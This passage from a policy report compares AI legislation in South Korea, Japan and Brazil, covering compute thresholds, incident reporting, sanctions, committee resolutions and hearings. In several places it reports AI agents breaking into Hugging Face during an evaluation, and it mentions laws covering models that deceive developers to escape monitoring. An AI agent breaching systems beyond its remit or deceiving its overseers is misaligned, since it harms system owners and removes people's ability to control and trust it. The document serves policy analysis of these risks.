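The act leaves the threshold to an enforcement decree. BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, lists three conditions that an AI system must meet together: its cumulative training compute is at least 10²⁶ operations, it uses state-of-the-art technology, and it risks a broad and serious impact on people's lives, physical safety and fundamental rights. The government calls such systems "high-performance AI". The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that this category is separate from high-impact AI, but that one system can belong to both and face both sets of duties.

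The third condition is the closest the rules come to mentioning catastrophe, but neither it nor the draft notice that BSA discusses mentions weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The notice, on which the ministry was consulting in August 2026, defines risk as the possibility and potential severity of harm to life, physical safety or fundamental rights. BSA objected that this definition is very wide because the Korean constitution's fundamental rights include property, privacy and the freedom to choose an occupation. A company could comply with an assessment that is mostly about discrimination and covers biological weapons only briefly.

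The notice would also require three reports after an incident. The company would have to notify the ministry within 24 hours of learning of the incident. Within seven days of that first report it would have to describe its immediate response, and within 15 days of the first report it would have to explain the cause, the damage and how it will prevent a recurrence. BSA called these deadlines too short. California allows 15 days for a first report, unless people are in imminent danger. BSA has a point about the final report, because investigators may need months to work out why a model behaved as it did. The 24-hour limit is easier to defend, since the company only has to tell the ministry that something happened. OpenAI took about three months to tell the Australian government that its agent had entered a public website.

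It is less certain that South Korea would hear about such a case. The draft defines an incident as a risk that materialises, or serious harm to public safety, because of a fault in the AI "or the like". An agent that breaks into a computer system to complete its task arguably has no fault, so the break-in may not count as an incident. California's law deals with this problem directly. According to BSA, it counts a loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

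A company that modifies someone else's model can become responsible too. If a developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and a customer adds 6 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.01 × 10²⁶, just over the threshold. Under the draft, the customer would have to assess the risks of the whole model, including training it never saw, and the original developer would have no duty. BSA wanted each company to answer only for its own part. That seems right, though few customers could afford so much extra training.

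The sanctions are light. According to Shin & Kim's *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024), the ministry first investigates a company that breaches Article 32 and orders it to stop or correct the violation. If the company ignores the order, the ministry can fine it up to 30 million won, about US$20,000. In the EU, the maximum fine for a model developer is at least €15 million. The order may matter more than the fine, because a large company will not want to defy a government publicly in a market it cares about.

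Foreign developers that exceed certain thresholds must appoint a representative in South Korea to submit their Article 32 results. In the draft decree of September 2025, one threshold was an average of a million Korean users a day. The representative gives the ministry someone to contact. Witnesses in Ottawa and Canberra had worried about the lack of such a contact but had not solved the problem.

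South Korean officials described the frontier duty as a world first. The EU's duties for models with systemic risk took effect in August 2025, more than five months before South Korea's, although the Commission could not yet enforce them.

### A model between the two thresholds

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the company reported that it had 405 billion parameters and had learned from 15.6 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives:

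6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

| | EU | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| Llama's compute as a share of it | 380% | 38% |
| Effect | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Outside Article 32 |

Meta would have needed a model with about 1.07 trillion parameters, more than two and a half times as many, to reach the Korean threshold with the same text. The Korean count also includes fine-tuning and data preparation, but these would have had to use more computation than the main training run to make up the difference.

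South Korea's threshold is also more rigid than the EU's. The duty applies only to models that exceed the threshold and meet the other two conditions, so it cannot cover a smaller model, however dangerous, unless the government changes the decree.

According to The Asia Business Daily, no model in the world met the Korean standard in September 2025, although the government expected one to meet it soon. When the act took effect in January 2026, officials still believed that no model met the standard. Developers seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders could not easily check this.

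The threshold was probably too high from the start, because the figure dated from Biden's 2023 order. If training becomes three times as efficient every year, a result that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in 2026, which is below even the EU's threshold. A model could therefore far surpass those that existed when Biden signed the order and still fall outside Article 32.

### ITIF's objection to compute

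The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, had wanted the Assembly to remove compute from Article 32. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* argues that compute measures the resources that go into a model, not what the model does once people use it. Different kinds of AI need very different amounts of compute, so a threshold that covers large language models may miss a powerful vision system, while a lower one would include many harmless systems. Fine-tuning can also make a model much more consequential with little additional compute, and better chips and algorithms soon make any threshold obsolete.

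ITIF proposed that South Korea's AI safety institute test models after deployment. The institute would focus on fields such as health care and finance, track failures and publish its findings. The results would show how AI behaves with real users, which a count of training operations does not measure.

ITIF is right about obsolescence, since training keeps getting more efficient. But its alternative has a serious weakness for the worst risks, because if a released model helps somebody make a pathogen, an evaluation a few months later comes too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, before there was any deployment for an institute to examine.

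Compute can be defended for the more modest purpose of deciding who must carry out an assessment. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, and a regulator can apply the rule without first agreeing with the company about whether a model is dangerous. The assessment then covers what the model can do. South Korea's two additional conditions also answer part of ITIF's complaint because they exempt harmless systems, but they do not bring in dangerous models below the threshold. To cover those, the ministry needs either a lower threshold, which it can set by decree, or a power like the Commission's to designate individual models. It could also adopt ITIF's evaluations and keep the threshold.

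The ministry may still change the rule. In March 2026 it set up a working group of academics, industry associations and civil society organisations to improve the act. BSA, a member, expected the group to consider whether compute was still the right criterion and whether the duty should apply to models or to the products that contain them. BSA asked the ministry to postpone the notice until the group had done so. A delay would spare companies from preparing for rules that might soon change, but it would leave Article 32 without detailed instructions for longer.

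The Assembly has turned its attention to promoting AI. In December 2025 the science committee planned another hearing, on five bills to promote AI, three of them about data centres, according to MLex's *Public hearing set for South Korea's proposed AI promotion laws* (2025). Later amendments to the act added articles on research institutes and on support for the cost of using AI, as its contents page from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) shows.

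### Enacted with few witnesses

| Claim or request | Step reached | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of the largest models should have a safety duty | Enacted | Article 32 |
| South Korea should have an AI safety institute | Enacted | Article 12 |
| Advanced AI could do broad and serious harm to human life | Enacted | Article 32 and the third condition in the decree |
| People could lose control of AI | None | No mention in press accounts of the hearings |

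South Korea's Assembly passed Article 32 without needing a witness to persuade it. This is close to the reverse of Canada, where members heard hours of testimony about catastrophe and passed nothing. The reported evidence for Article 32 consists mainly of two bills and a written request from groups worried about workers and rights. Officials had prepared for the Seoul summit and knew the foreign laws, so they may still have had catastrophic risks in mind when they drafted the conditions.

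The lack of opposition probably helped Article 32 pass more than any argument did. It imposed no immediate costs on Korean companies, and the foreign developers it might eventually cover had little reason to fight over a fine of US$20,000. In Europe, by contrast, Mistral and Aleph Alpha expected the rules to affect them and got their governments to object.

The Act passed easily, but this left its duty for the largest models vague. Nobody at the hearings had to say which dangers a developer should look for, how to test for them, or what should happen if a company finds one and releases the model anyway. Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister for AI policy, told reporters that the legislation had not passed "because it's perfect", but because the country needed a foundation for further discussion. Most of the further discussion about this duty has been between the ministry and the companies it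 would regulate.

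## Japan's AI Promotion Act in the Diet

The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, five months after South Korea passed its AI law. The whole act was in force by 1 September. It has 28 articles, imposes no fines, and has no counterpart to the Korean law's duty on developers of the largest models. The committees that examined the bill put their concerns about serious risk into two supplementary resolutions, which are political requests without legal force.

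### Why the government wanted a law

In August 2024 the government set up a study group on how to regulate AI. The group published a draft report in December, took comments until 23 January and delivered the final version on 4 February 2025, according to the lawyer Fukuoka Shinnosuke (2025) in *AI新法を読み解く* ("Understanding the new AI law"). The Cabinet sent a bill to the Diet on 28 February.

Officials had seemed keener on regulation in the first half of 2024. The study group's report was "markedly more cautious", according to an analysis published by The Republic of Agora (2025). The group preferred existing laws for each sector to a broad AI law, on the principle of technological neutrality, which means that the law should treat the same conduct alike whatever tools people use, so fraud with a cloned voice is treated like any other fraud. The group also relied on companies to reduce risks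 voluntarily, while the government would watch for new ones.

When the group met to discuss its final report, the digital minister, Taira Masaaki, said that Japan aimed to be the most "AI-friendly" country in the world by minimising risks and maximising benefits (Cabinet Office, minutes of 4 February 2025). The group's deputy chair was the director of Japan's AI Safety Institute, so the government chose this approach with its own safety specialists present.

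To justify the bill, the government compared Japan with other countries. The figures in this comparison come from the Cabinet Office's summary of the bill (2025), which took them from a ministry survey and a KPMG poll.

| | Japan | Germany | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who use generative AI | 9% | 35% | 46% | 56% |
| Companies that use it in their work | 47% | 73% | 85% | 84% |
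| People who think current rules are enough to use AI safely | 13% | 39% | 30% | 74% |
| People who think AI needs regulation | 77% | 65% | 67% | 56% |

Japan also ranked twelfth in private investment in AI in 2023, with about US$0.7 billion compared with US$67 billion in the United States. The government concluded that it needed a new law, in addition to criminal and sector law, to both promote innovation and deal with risks. The poll supports this particular law less strongly than the usage figures do, because most Japanese respondents wanted regulation and the act contains very few rules.

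Japan has an unusually strong reason to want automation, and anyone who asks the Diet to slow AI down has to explain how the country would otherwise make up for its lost workers. The working-age population outside Tokyo fell by about 15 million in 30 years, according to slides from the Cabinet Office (2026). The slides cite an estimate that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could save the labour of about 12 million workers.

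### What the act does

The act creates an AI Strategy Headquarters, led by the prime minister and with every minister as a member. The headquarters prepares a national plan for AI research and use. The government must also write guidelines that follow international norms, gather information, and investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights or interests. It can then give companies guidance and advice. Companies must cooperate with government measures, according to the Cabinet Office's outline of the act (November 2025), but the act sets no penalty for failing to do so.

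If a company's chatbot gave hundreds of patients dangerous medical advice, the government could investigate, ask the company to explain itself and advise it to change the product. If the company refused, the government would have to find a breach of another law, such as the rules on medical devices, or rely on bad publicity.

The Act is stronger than it may look to a foreign reader, because Japanese ministries have long steered companies through informal guidance. A bank or drug maker that needs a ministry's goodwill usually complies. This method is less suited to frontier AI because most developers are abroad and need little from a Japanese ministry.

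The act has no compute threshold and no separate duty for developers of frontier models. A company that trains the largest models has the same general duty to cooperate as a shop that uses a chatbot to answer customers.

Japan addresses catastrophic risk mainly through the guidelines. The most relevant international norm is the code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 governments agreed on in 2023, when Japan chaired the group. Its list of dangers resembles the one in recital 110 of the EU's AI Act, but companies in Japan follow the code voluntarily.

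### The bill in committee

Both houses sent the bill to their Cabinet Committees. The governing coalition had lost its lower-house majority in October 2024, so it needed opposition votes. On 18 April the lower house committee approved the bill with support from the two governing parties and two opposition parties, the Constitutional Democrats and the centre-right Nippon Ishin. The Communists and the left-wing party Reiwa voted against it, according to Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Shiokawa calls for banning military use of AI* (2025).

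The Communist member Shiokawa Tetsuya argued before the vote that Japan should prohibit AI in military domains. He was worried about deliberate use by states, whereas most safety witnesses in Ottawa and Canberra described dangers from terrorists or from the AI system itself. The bill, by contrast, called AI "an important technology from the viewpoint of security", as The Japan Times (2025) reported when the full lower house passed it on 24 April.

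The upper house discussed the bill in a plenary session on 16 May and passed it on 28 May, according to The Japan News' *Japan's House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill* (2025). The whole process took exactly three months, whereas Canada's bill had been before Parliament for two and a half years when it died.

### The two supplementary resolutions

Diet committees often attach a supplementary resolution to a bill they approve. The resolution states how members want the government to apply the law, but courts cannot enforce it. It also gives opposition parties something to show for their support. The House of Representatives Cabinet Committee's resolution (2025) on the AI bill has 15 items, and the House of Councillors Cabinet Committee's resolution (2025) has 20. Neither mentions AGI, weapons or loss of control. These omissions are poor evidence of what people said in the debates, because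 the resolutions contain only what the parties could agree on and do not attribute any item to a witness or member.

Three requests bear on severe risk. In the first and most surprising, both committees used identical words to ask the government to promote research on "AI alignment", which they defined as making AI operate in line with human ethics, values and purposes. This is the technical problem behind most arguments about loss of control. Australia's Senate committee had heard witnesses on loss of control but did not recommend research into it.

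The clause is still easy to satisfy. Alignment research includes both studying whether a very capable system would resist correction and stopping a chatbot from insulting its users. The committees did not say which they meant, how much the government should spend or who should do the research. The same item also makes a general demand that AI respect human dignity, which suggests members were thinking about ethics at least as much as control.

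The second request addresses a gap that members had evidently noticed in the bill, which gave the government no way to respond when a company ignored its advice. The lower house committee first warned officials not to burden companies or demand too much disclosure. It then asked the government to study effective measures against companies that do not follow guidance on matters that could give rise to "serious risk", and to act on the results.

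The upper house committee broadened this request. It left out the words "serious risk", so its version covers any company that ignores guidance, and it added overseas companies, for which it also wanted closer international cooperation. The committee also asked for a system to detect actual or potential accidents early. This would be useful for frontier AI, but the committee did not propose requiring developers to report anything.

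The third request is that the government should consider rules whose strictness depends on the degree of risk if new risks materialise that existing laws and guidelines cannot easily handle. The Japanese verb for "materialise" can mean either that the harm has occurred or that the risk has become apparent. Waiting for the harm would be too late for an engineered pandemic, but under the second reading, a laboratory test in which a model helped design a pathogen would be enough to meet the condition.

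The committees' resolutions were far more specific about existing harms than about catastrophe. Both asked for strict enforcement against deepfake pornography, particularly of children, as well as protection of victims and stronger demands that websites remove illegal images. The upper house committee also considered the effects of heat and shade from data centres on their neighbours.

### The argument over binding duties

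In March 2025, *AI Bill* (2025), an editorial in The Japan News, said the government had originally been cautious about legislation because it might hinder development. The newspaper saw the bill as a change of policy but thought the government still put development first. It urged the government and all parties to consider revising the bill to make it more effective, citing fake images, plausible false text and their use in crime.

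The government can reasonably rely on existing law for those examples, but less so where nobody intended the harm. Criminal law usually requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI told its agents to break into Hugging Face in 2026. A court might find negligence in such a case, but negligence cases are a slow and uncertain way to make a developer contain its experiments.

The lower house committee wanted public support for Japanese models, noting that foreign companies supply most of the generative AI services in Japan and that these services have trouble with Japanese. A stricter law that put heavy duties on the whole industry might have delayed Japanese models while doing little about American ones, unless Japan was prepared to keep foreign products out. But a duty on only a handful of frontier developers would have placed very little burden on Japanese start-ups, as South Korea had just shown.

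In November 2025 the government's regulatory reform office told an expert panel that it would review existing rules that obstruct the use of AI, topic by topic and from the user's point of view. It also mentioned new guidelines and protective technology. Still, leaving AI to existing law gives less protection if the government is loosening some of that law.

### The safety institute and the national plan

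Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body, according to a timeline from the Washington think tank CSIS (2025). Japan did not yet have an AI bill, so the institute could not have been a response to the Diet's debate on the act. Britain and the United States had announced institutes three months before Japan's opened.

The institute studies AI security and develops tools for it, according to slides from a briefing by Kiuchi Minoru, the minister for AI strategy (Foreign Press Center Japan [FPCJ], 2025). Kiuchi listed risks including crime, data leaks, cyberattacks, disinformation, job losses and copyright. His slides also set out the AI policies in the government's 2025 innovation strategy, one of which was to collect information on big technology companies' safety measures. Collecting this information is probably the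 government's most useful power over frontier AI, though it depends on the companies' willingness to answer. Officials who know what developers test for can at least notice what the tests leave out.

The same strategy listed AI agents and other "high-performance AI" under promoting AI use, as technology that Japan should develop and adopt faster. In Ottawa, by contrast, Bengio had described AI autonomy as central to the danger.

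Both committees had asked for an expert body to advise the new headquarters, with members who understood the ethical, legal and social problems of AI. The body first met on 19 September 2025, under Matsuo Yutaka, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo. Of the sixteen members who attended, seven worked for companies such as Sony, NEC and the start-up Sakana AI. The others included a legal scholar, two practising lawyers and the safety institute's director, Murakami Akiko (Cabinet Office, minutes of 19 September 2025).

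The opening remarks at the panel's meeting on 4 November called for faster work on strengthening the institute and welcomed its agreement to cooperate with a private company. They treated safety mainly as a condition for adoption, describing the first national plan and the guidelines, both due by the end of the year, as the key to easing public anxiety and encouraging people to use AI (Cabinet Office, minutes of 4 November 2025).

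By June 2026 the government was consulting on another draft of the plan. The Japan Association of New Economy (2026), a business group, complained that the government had allowed less than a week for comments. It asked for about a month and said it had made the same complaint about the guidelines. Volunteers or academics who wanted to raise the dangers of advanced models would have found it harder to reply in a few days than a trade association with a policy department would. In July the Cabinet Office named its priorities as AI for particular industries and "physical AI", meaning AI in robots and other machines.

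### How far the Diet went

| Claim or request | Step reached | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The government should support alignment research | Recommended | First item of both resolutions |
| Some AI risks are serious enough to need measures against companies that ignore guidance | Endorsed | Lower house resolution, item 9 |
| Japan should have an AI safety institute | Funded | Created in February 2024, before the bill |
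| People could lose control of AI or use it to build weapons | At most heard | Neither resolution names these dangers |
| Developers of frontier models should have a separate duty | At most heard | Absent from the act and both resolutions |

The first entry is included on a generous reading. The committees asked for a specific measure, alignment research, but did not name loss of control, the main danger it could prevent. The second entry concerns serious risk in general. The lower house committee did not define that term, and a serious risk need not be catastrophic.

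The conditional request for regulation may come to matter more than either. The act has a review clause, and both committees asked the government to keep reviewing the law because AI progress was accelerating. Since the break-ins by AI agents in 2026, a Diet member who wants binding duties for frontier developers can argue that a new risk has materialised and that the government should consider the rules both committees asked for.

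## Brazil's Senate bill on AI

Brazil's Senate passed a general AI bill, Bill 2338/2023, on 10 December 2024. It would ban autonomous weapons, with a large exception, and put extra duties on developers of general-purpose and generative models that pose "systemic risk". The lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, was still discussing it on 1 October 2026. Much of the testimony at the Senate's hearings concerned discrimination, copyright or Brazil's place in the world economy, so it is not obvious how a rule for powerful models got into the bill.

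### The jurists' draft

In 2022 the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, set up a commission of jurists to write a first draft of AI legislation. The jurists sought advice from abroad, and Senate minutes list speakers from IBM and from universities in Washington, Madrid and Coimbra for a seminar on 10 June (Senado Federal, 2022). The commission reported that December, and Pacheco introduced its draft as a bill in 2023.

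The draft sorted AI by use. It banned a few uses, such as government social scoring, because of their "excessive risk", and set stricter duties for a list of high-risk uses. The developer of a general-purpose system had to assess only the uses it had indicated. The European Commission's original draft of the AI Act had the same weakness.

ChatGPT had come out only the month before the jurists reported. The Coalizão pela Inovação e Responsabilidade em Inteligência Artificial, a coalition of business groups, saw this as a reason to slow down. In *A regulação da inteligência artificial no Brasil deve levar em conta* (2023), it complained that the Senate was rushing a text that predated most Brazilians' experience of generative AI. In Ottawa, Bengio told members that the same technology was a reason to hurry.

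Rights groups wanted a law mostly because of harms already happening. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei n° 2338/2023* (2023) presents regulation as a way to stop AI from perpetuating racism and other structural discrimination. Civil society organisations also objected that the commission had no Black or Indigenous jurists and had not adopted their proposed ban on facial recognition, according to Ação Educativa's *A importância da Participação Social na Regulação da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024).

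### Fourteen hearings

The Senate gave the bill to a temporary committee. On 17 August 2023, the committee chose Carlos Viana as chair and Marcos Pontes, a former science minister, as vice-chair. Eduardo Gomes became rapporteur. The committee originally had 120 days to finish but took almost sixteen months.

The Senate committee held 14 hearings between October 2023 and September 2024. Ana Luíza Gomes's master's dissertation, *A construção da governança algorítmica no Brasil* (2026), used software to group passages from the transcripts by the words they have in common. The software found five groups.

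| Subject of the passages | Share of the text |
|---|---|
| Global context and innovation | 35.5% |
| Governance and risks | 33.1% |
| Thanks and procedure | 22.5% |
| Informal explanation | 6.6% |
| Official openings | 2.3% |

Procedure and small talk therefore took up almost as much of the record as risk did. The most typical words in the risk group include "systems", "high", "governance" and "transparency", which suggests that speakers mostly discussed how to regulate high-risk uses. However, if speakers had said only a few sentences about extinction, the method would have missed them, because that is too little text to form its own group.

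The dissertation also reports that hearings with more talk of governance had less talk of innovation, with a correlation of −0.743, and treats this as a sign of antagonism between the two. Part of the correlation arises because the shares in each hearing add up to 100%, so when one large group grows, the rest has to shrink.

Of the 104 speakers, who included members of Congress, 26 came from universities and research bodies and 22 from trade and professional associations. Only six represented individual companies, but industry was represented more widely than that, because the associations spoke for banks, software developers and telecoms firms. At one hearing in July 2024, the guests included a manager from Google Brasil and the innovation director of the banking federation, according to the Senado Federal.

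In October 2023, Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor who had served on the jurists' commission, made a detailed case for protecting rights. She cited a survey that found 90% of the people arrested through facial recognition in Brazil were Black. She also warned that generative AI's errors and capacity to spread disinformation could harm democracy.

The singers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat spoke for artists. Ana Luíza Gomes counts only five speakers from outside the technical, political and business elite: the two singers, an Indigenous leader, a Black activist and a trade union lawyer. She omits the heads of associations for dubbing and children's literature, who also testified, but such speakers would still be few if she included them.

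### A frightened witness and his colleagues

The hearing on 18 October 2023 covered AI in universities and research. Fábio Borges de Oliveira, director of the National Laboratory for Scientific Computing, told senators about a company whose machine was roughly a thousand times faster than the fastest academic computer in Latin America, and said it was doing "surreal things". He compared AI to a tractor, a tool whose effects depend on how people use it, but also called it the last technological wave, because people would build every later technology on it (Senado Federal's *6ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023)).

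Antonio Rocha, a professor at the Fluminense Federal University, tried to calm people who feared for their jobs. He said AI could adapt existing ideas but would still need humans to invent new ones, at least in the near future. Oliveira replied that his colleague did not need to be terrified, because "I am already terrified for you." He said machines already painted pictures and composed hit songs, and that he did not know how to define creativity.

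Oliveira's main examples were a machine-written book that had outsold both of his own and AI-written grant applications that were better than many scientists' own. He did not predict extinction or give a date for more capable systems, and he stressed that he was describing the present, not something 20 or 30 years away. He also warned against demanding proof of safety, arguing that nobody would have flown if engineers had first had to show that planes never crash. That argument is fair for a technology whose accidents kill a limited number of people, but it does not apply to an accident that could kill millions.

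Lisandro Granville, a computer scientist from Rio Grande do Sul, said he was less terrified. He recalled that people once feared the PlayStation was powerful enough to help build an atomic bomb, and that governments even regulated it. One false alarm is weak evidence about the next warning. The story is a better argument against relying on computing power thresholds alone, because a threshold that seems high in one decade may cover game consoles in the next.

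André de Carvalho, who directed the mathematics and computing institute at the University of São Paulo, also wanted to reassure people, but he made the boldest safety proposal of the day, an international body similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change or the International Atomic Energy Agency. He feared that a country with permissive rules would attract investment and researchers and then export the harm. The climate panel reviews science and the atomic agency inspects nuclear plants, and Carvalho did not say which role he had in mind. Either would be hard to arrange. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping ruled out regulating AI when they met in late September 2026, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

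Pontes, who was chairing, asked the witnesses about the limits of current hardware and software, a subject he thought might calm the discussion. He then drew on his knowledge of aviation, where pilots who get used to automatic systems may be unable to take over when those systems fail. He thought AI could make other professionals similarly dependent. People can lose control of a technology by forgetting how to do without it, but this is a different problem from a system that resists correction, since pilots, for example, can still practise flying by hand.

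### What the rapporteur kept and cut

The bill attracted almost 200 amendments, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024). The Senado Federal recorded that, in one version of his report, the rapporteur accepted 26 of the first 148 in full and 23 in part.

The bill's final text gave researchers much of what they wanted. Rocha and Granville had both asked senators not to hamper research, and the text does not apply to research and tests before a system's release. In July 2024 Wagner Meira Júnior, a computer scientist from Minas Gerais, thanked the rapporteur for separating research from commercial use and for planning a committee of AI scientists.

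The bill has an exemption for tests, as the EU's law does, so after an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, the developer could argue that the law did not apply.

The text would also benefit artists by making commercial developers pay to use protected works for AI, though research bodies, museums and journalists could use them under certain conditions. Paula Lavigne, who leads a musicians' association, defended the copyright rules before the vote, according to Congresso em Foco's *Parecer de regulamentação da inteligência artificial busca proteger direitos autorais*.

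Technology companies got the main change they wanted. An earlier draft classed the AI systems of internet platforms such as Google and Facebook as high-risk, which would have given the platforms more responsibilities. The rapporteur left this passage out after the companies lobbied hard against it, Congresso em Foco reported. An earlier attempt to hold the committee vote had failed. Brasil de Fato blamed lobbying by technology firms and the national industry confederation, as well as resistance from the right.

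The last dispute was about disinformation. The opposition saw passages requiring AI systems to respect "information integrity" as a threat to free speech. The rapporteur, himself from an opposition party, had said in July that the bill should not get mixed up with elections or freedom of expression. He removed some of the passages, and on 5 December a deal between government and opposition allowed the committee to approve the bill without a recorded vote, according to Brasil de Fato. Catastrophic risk does not seem to have been part of the negotiations.

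Five days later the full Senate also approved the bill without recording individual votes. Only Hamilton Mourão, Cleitinho and Eduardo Girão declared their opposition, according to Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs*.

### Banned weapons and high-risk uses

Developers and users must classify a system's risk before they put it on the market. If the risk is excessive, the system is illegal. El Venezolano News' *En qué consiste la ley preventiva sobre la IA que debaten* lists these uses:

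- inducing people to behave in ways that damage health, safety or fundamental rights
- exploiting users' vulnerabilities
- scoring citizens by their behaviour or personality to decide on public services
- predicting from people's personality or past conduct whether they will commit crimes
- producing or spreading child sexual abuse material
- autonomous weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention

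The bill also restricts live facial recognition in public places but allows it in some cases, so the rights groups got less than the full ban they wanted.

General AI laws rarely ban autonomous weapons, as this bill would. The ban would matter a great deal if it applied to the armed forces, but an outline by the Chamber of Deputies lists national defence among the subjects outside the bill's scope. The army could therefore probably develop such a weapon without breaking the law. The ban would still cover police forces and private security companies, which may be why it survived negotiations that removed more expensive rules. South Korea's law also excludes defence, but it does not ban autonomous weapons.

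High-risk uses stay legal but carry duties, including an assessment of their effect on people's rights. Examples from the Chamber's outline are self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and procedures, and systems that control access to essential services. Pontes thought the approach was too blunt. According to Congresso em Foco, he gave one of the drafts 60 points out of 100 and warned that treating everything in health care as high-risk would discourage development. Gillian Hadfield had made a similar complaint about Canada's bill, but she also wanted the law to cover dangerous systems outside the listed fields. Brazil's rules for general-purpose models can cover some of those systems.

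### The duties for systemic risk

The bill defines systemic risk as possible harm from a general-purpose or generative system that has a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights. Before selling access to a system that poses this risk, the developer must document its tests for reasonably foreseeable dangers, record any dangers it could not remove, and publish a summary of the training data. It must also write technical documentation and instructions that other companies can understand.

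Life and physical safety are fundamental rights, so a model that helped somebody start an epidemic would clearly meet this definition. But a model that spread false stories about a minority could meet it too, and the definition doesn't require developers to look for one danger before the other. The EU also protects fundamental rights, but recital 110 of its AI Act names biological weapons, cyberattacks and problems of control. Brazil's definition leaves companies as free to neglect these dangers as South Korea's draft notice does.

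The bill sets no compute threshold, which would soon go out of date. Instead, the developer first judges whether its own model poses systemic risk, and if it decides that the model does not, the regulator has to show otherwise. The data protection authority, which would coordinate supervision, knows a good deal about privacy and discrimination but would need outside help to judge whether a model could assist a virologist.

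Most of these duties have a European source. Senator Alessandro Vieira proposed two amendments on technical documentation, which the rapporteur partly accepted, according to the Senado Federal. The resulting clause requires "intelligible" instructions for use, so that companies further down the supply chain understand the system. Article 28b of the European Parliament's 2023 position, which the final AI Act replaced, would also have required "intelligible instructions for use" to help such companies. Both texts cover reasonably foreseeable risks and include a duty to document any that remain. The term "systemic risk" comes from the final AI Act. Senators had also heard from a European Commission official, the only witness from an international organisation.

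Another of Vieira's amendments extended the duties on general-purpose systems to cover generative systems too. Most leading chatbots are both, so the amendment changes little for frontier AI, but it stops the developer of an image generator from avoiding the duties by arguing that its product has only one purpose.

Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025) deny that the bill is a copy of the European law. They point out that the Senate went through four new versions after many hearings, and that the European text runs to more than 200 pages. They have a stake in the matter, since Mendes helped to write the original draft and both she and Bioni testified. They are right about the bill as a whole, particularly its supervision by existing authorities in each sector, but less convincing about the duties for large models, where the wording is very close to that of the European law.

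The testimony probably had more influence on the bill's definition of systemic risk. European negotiators took their list of severe dangers from agreements between governments. Brazil had accepted one of these, the Bletchley Declaration, in November 2023, on the same day as the committee's fourteenth meeting. The senators could have used the same list, but they defined systemic risk by its effect on fundamental rights, which Mendes and the rights groups had raised with them from the start.

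| Claim or request | Step reached | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI weapons should not choose and attack targets by themselves | Recommended | Ban passed by the Senate, with national defence outside its scope |
| Developers should have duties for models with systemic risk | Recommended | Passed by the Senate only |
| AI needs an international body like those for climate or nuclear energy | Heard | Carvalho's testimony |

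The second entry is a generous reading, because the Senate asked for a specific measure but directed it at harm to rights in general. A member who wanted to use the bill against catastrophic risk would have to rely on the regulator to specify which dangers developers must test for.

### In the Chamber of Deputies

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025. A special committee led by Luísa Canziani, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur, planned to hold hearings before writing its report (Câmara dos Deputados, *Plano de Trabalho*, 2025). It held 12 between 20 May and 30 September, according to a study of the sessions by Data Privacy Brasil (2025).

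The deputies had not settled whether to regulate foundation models themselves or only the systems that companies build with them, a choice that will determine what happens to the duties for systemic risk. In *Conceitos de IA e Modelos de Regulação* (2025), Brasscom, which represents technology companies, urged the committee to look beyond Europe, favor light, flexible regulation, and leave subjects such as copyright to existing laws. Ribeiro told a business conference that generative AI "completely changes" the view people had when the discussions began (Correio Braziliense, 2025). He used this to argue for updating Brazil's approach, though it could support either stricter rules for models or a fresh start.

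In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote, saying that deputies were still drafting their text and wanted to reach an understanding with the Senate first (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). The Senate would make the final decision on any changes. By mid-July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 1 October the bill was still under discussion, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias. The Senate's provisions on weapons and systemic risk were still the only ones that either house had passed.

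This bill is less vulnerable to an election than Canada's was. Under the Chamber's rules, Senate bills survive the end of a term, so the deputies who take office in February 2027 can continue with the same text if their predecessors have not voted on it.

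## Parliaments' technology assessment offices on generative AI

Members in Ottawa or Brasília had to decide for themselves which witnesses to believe. Several European parliaments have a technology assessment office to help with such decisions. Its staff or members read the research, question experts who disagree and report to parliament, sometimes before a hearing and sometimes instead of one. A busy member may read nothing else about AI, so the office's doubts about a forecast can influence members more than a sceptical witness's testimony.

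### Who writes the assessments

In France, members of parliament assess technology themselves through OPECST, the office for evaluating scientific and technological choices, which consists of 18 deputies and 18 senators. The office appoints a few of them as rapporteurs, who hold hearings, make visits and draft a report for the others to adopt. Its president, Stéphane Piednoir, told colleagues that its reports should lead to the broadest possible scientific consensus and leave party politics to the chambers, according to OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 198* (2024). That aim is sensible where scientists largely agree, but they disagree about when AGI will arrive and whether it would be dangerous, so on those questions the office can either describe the disagreement or take a side.

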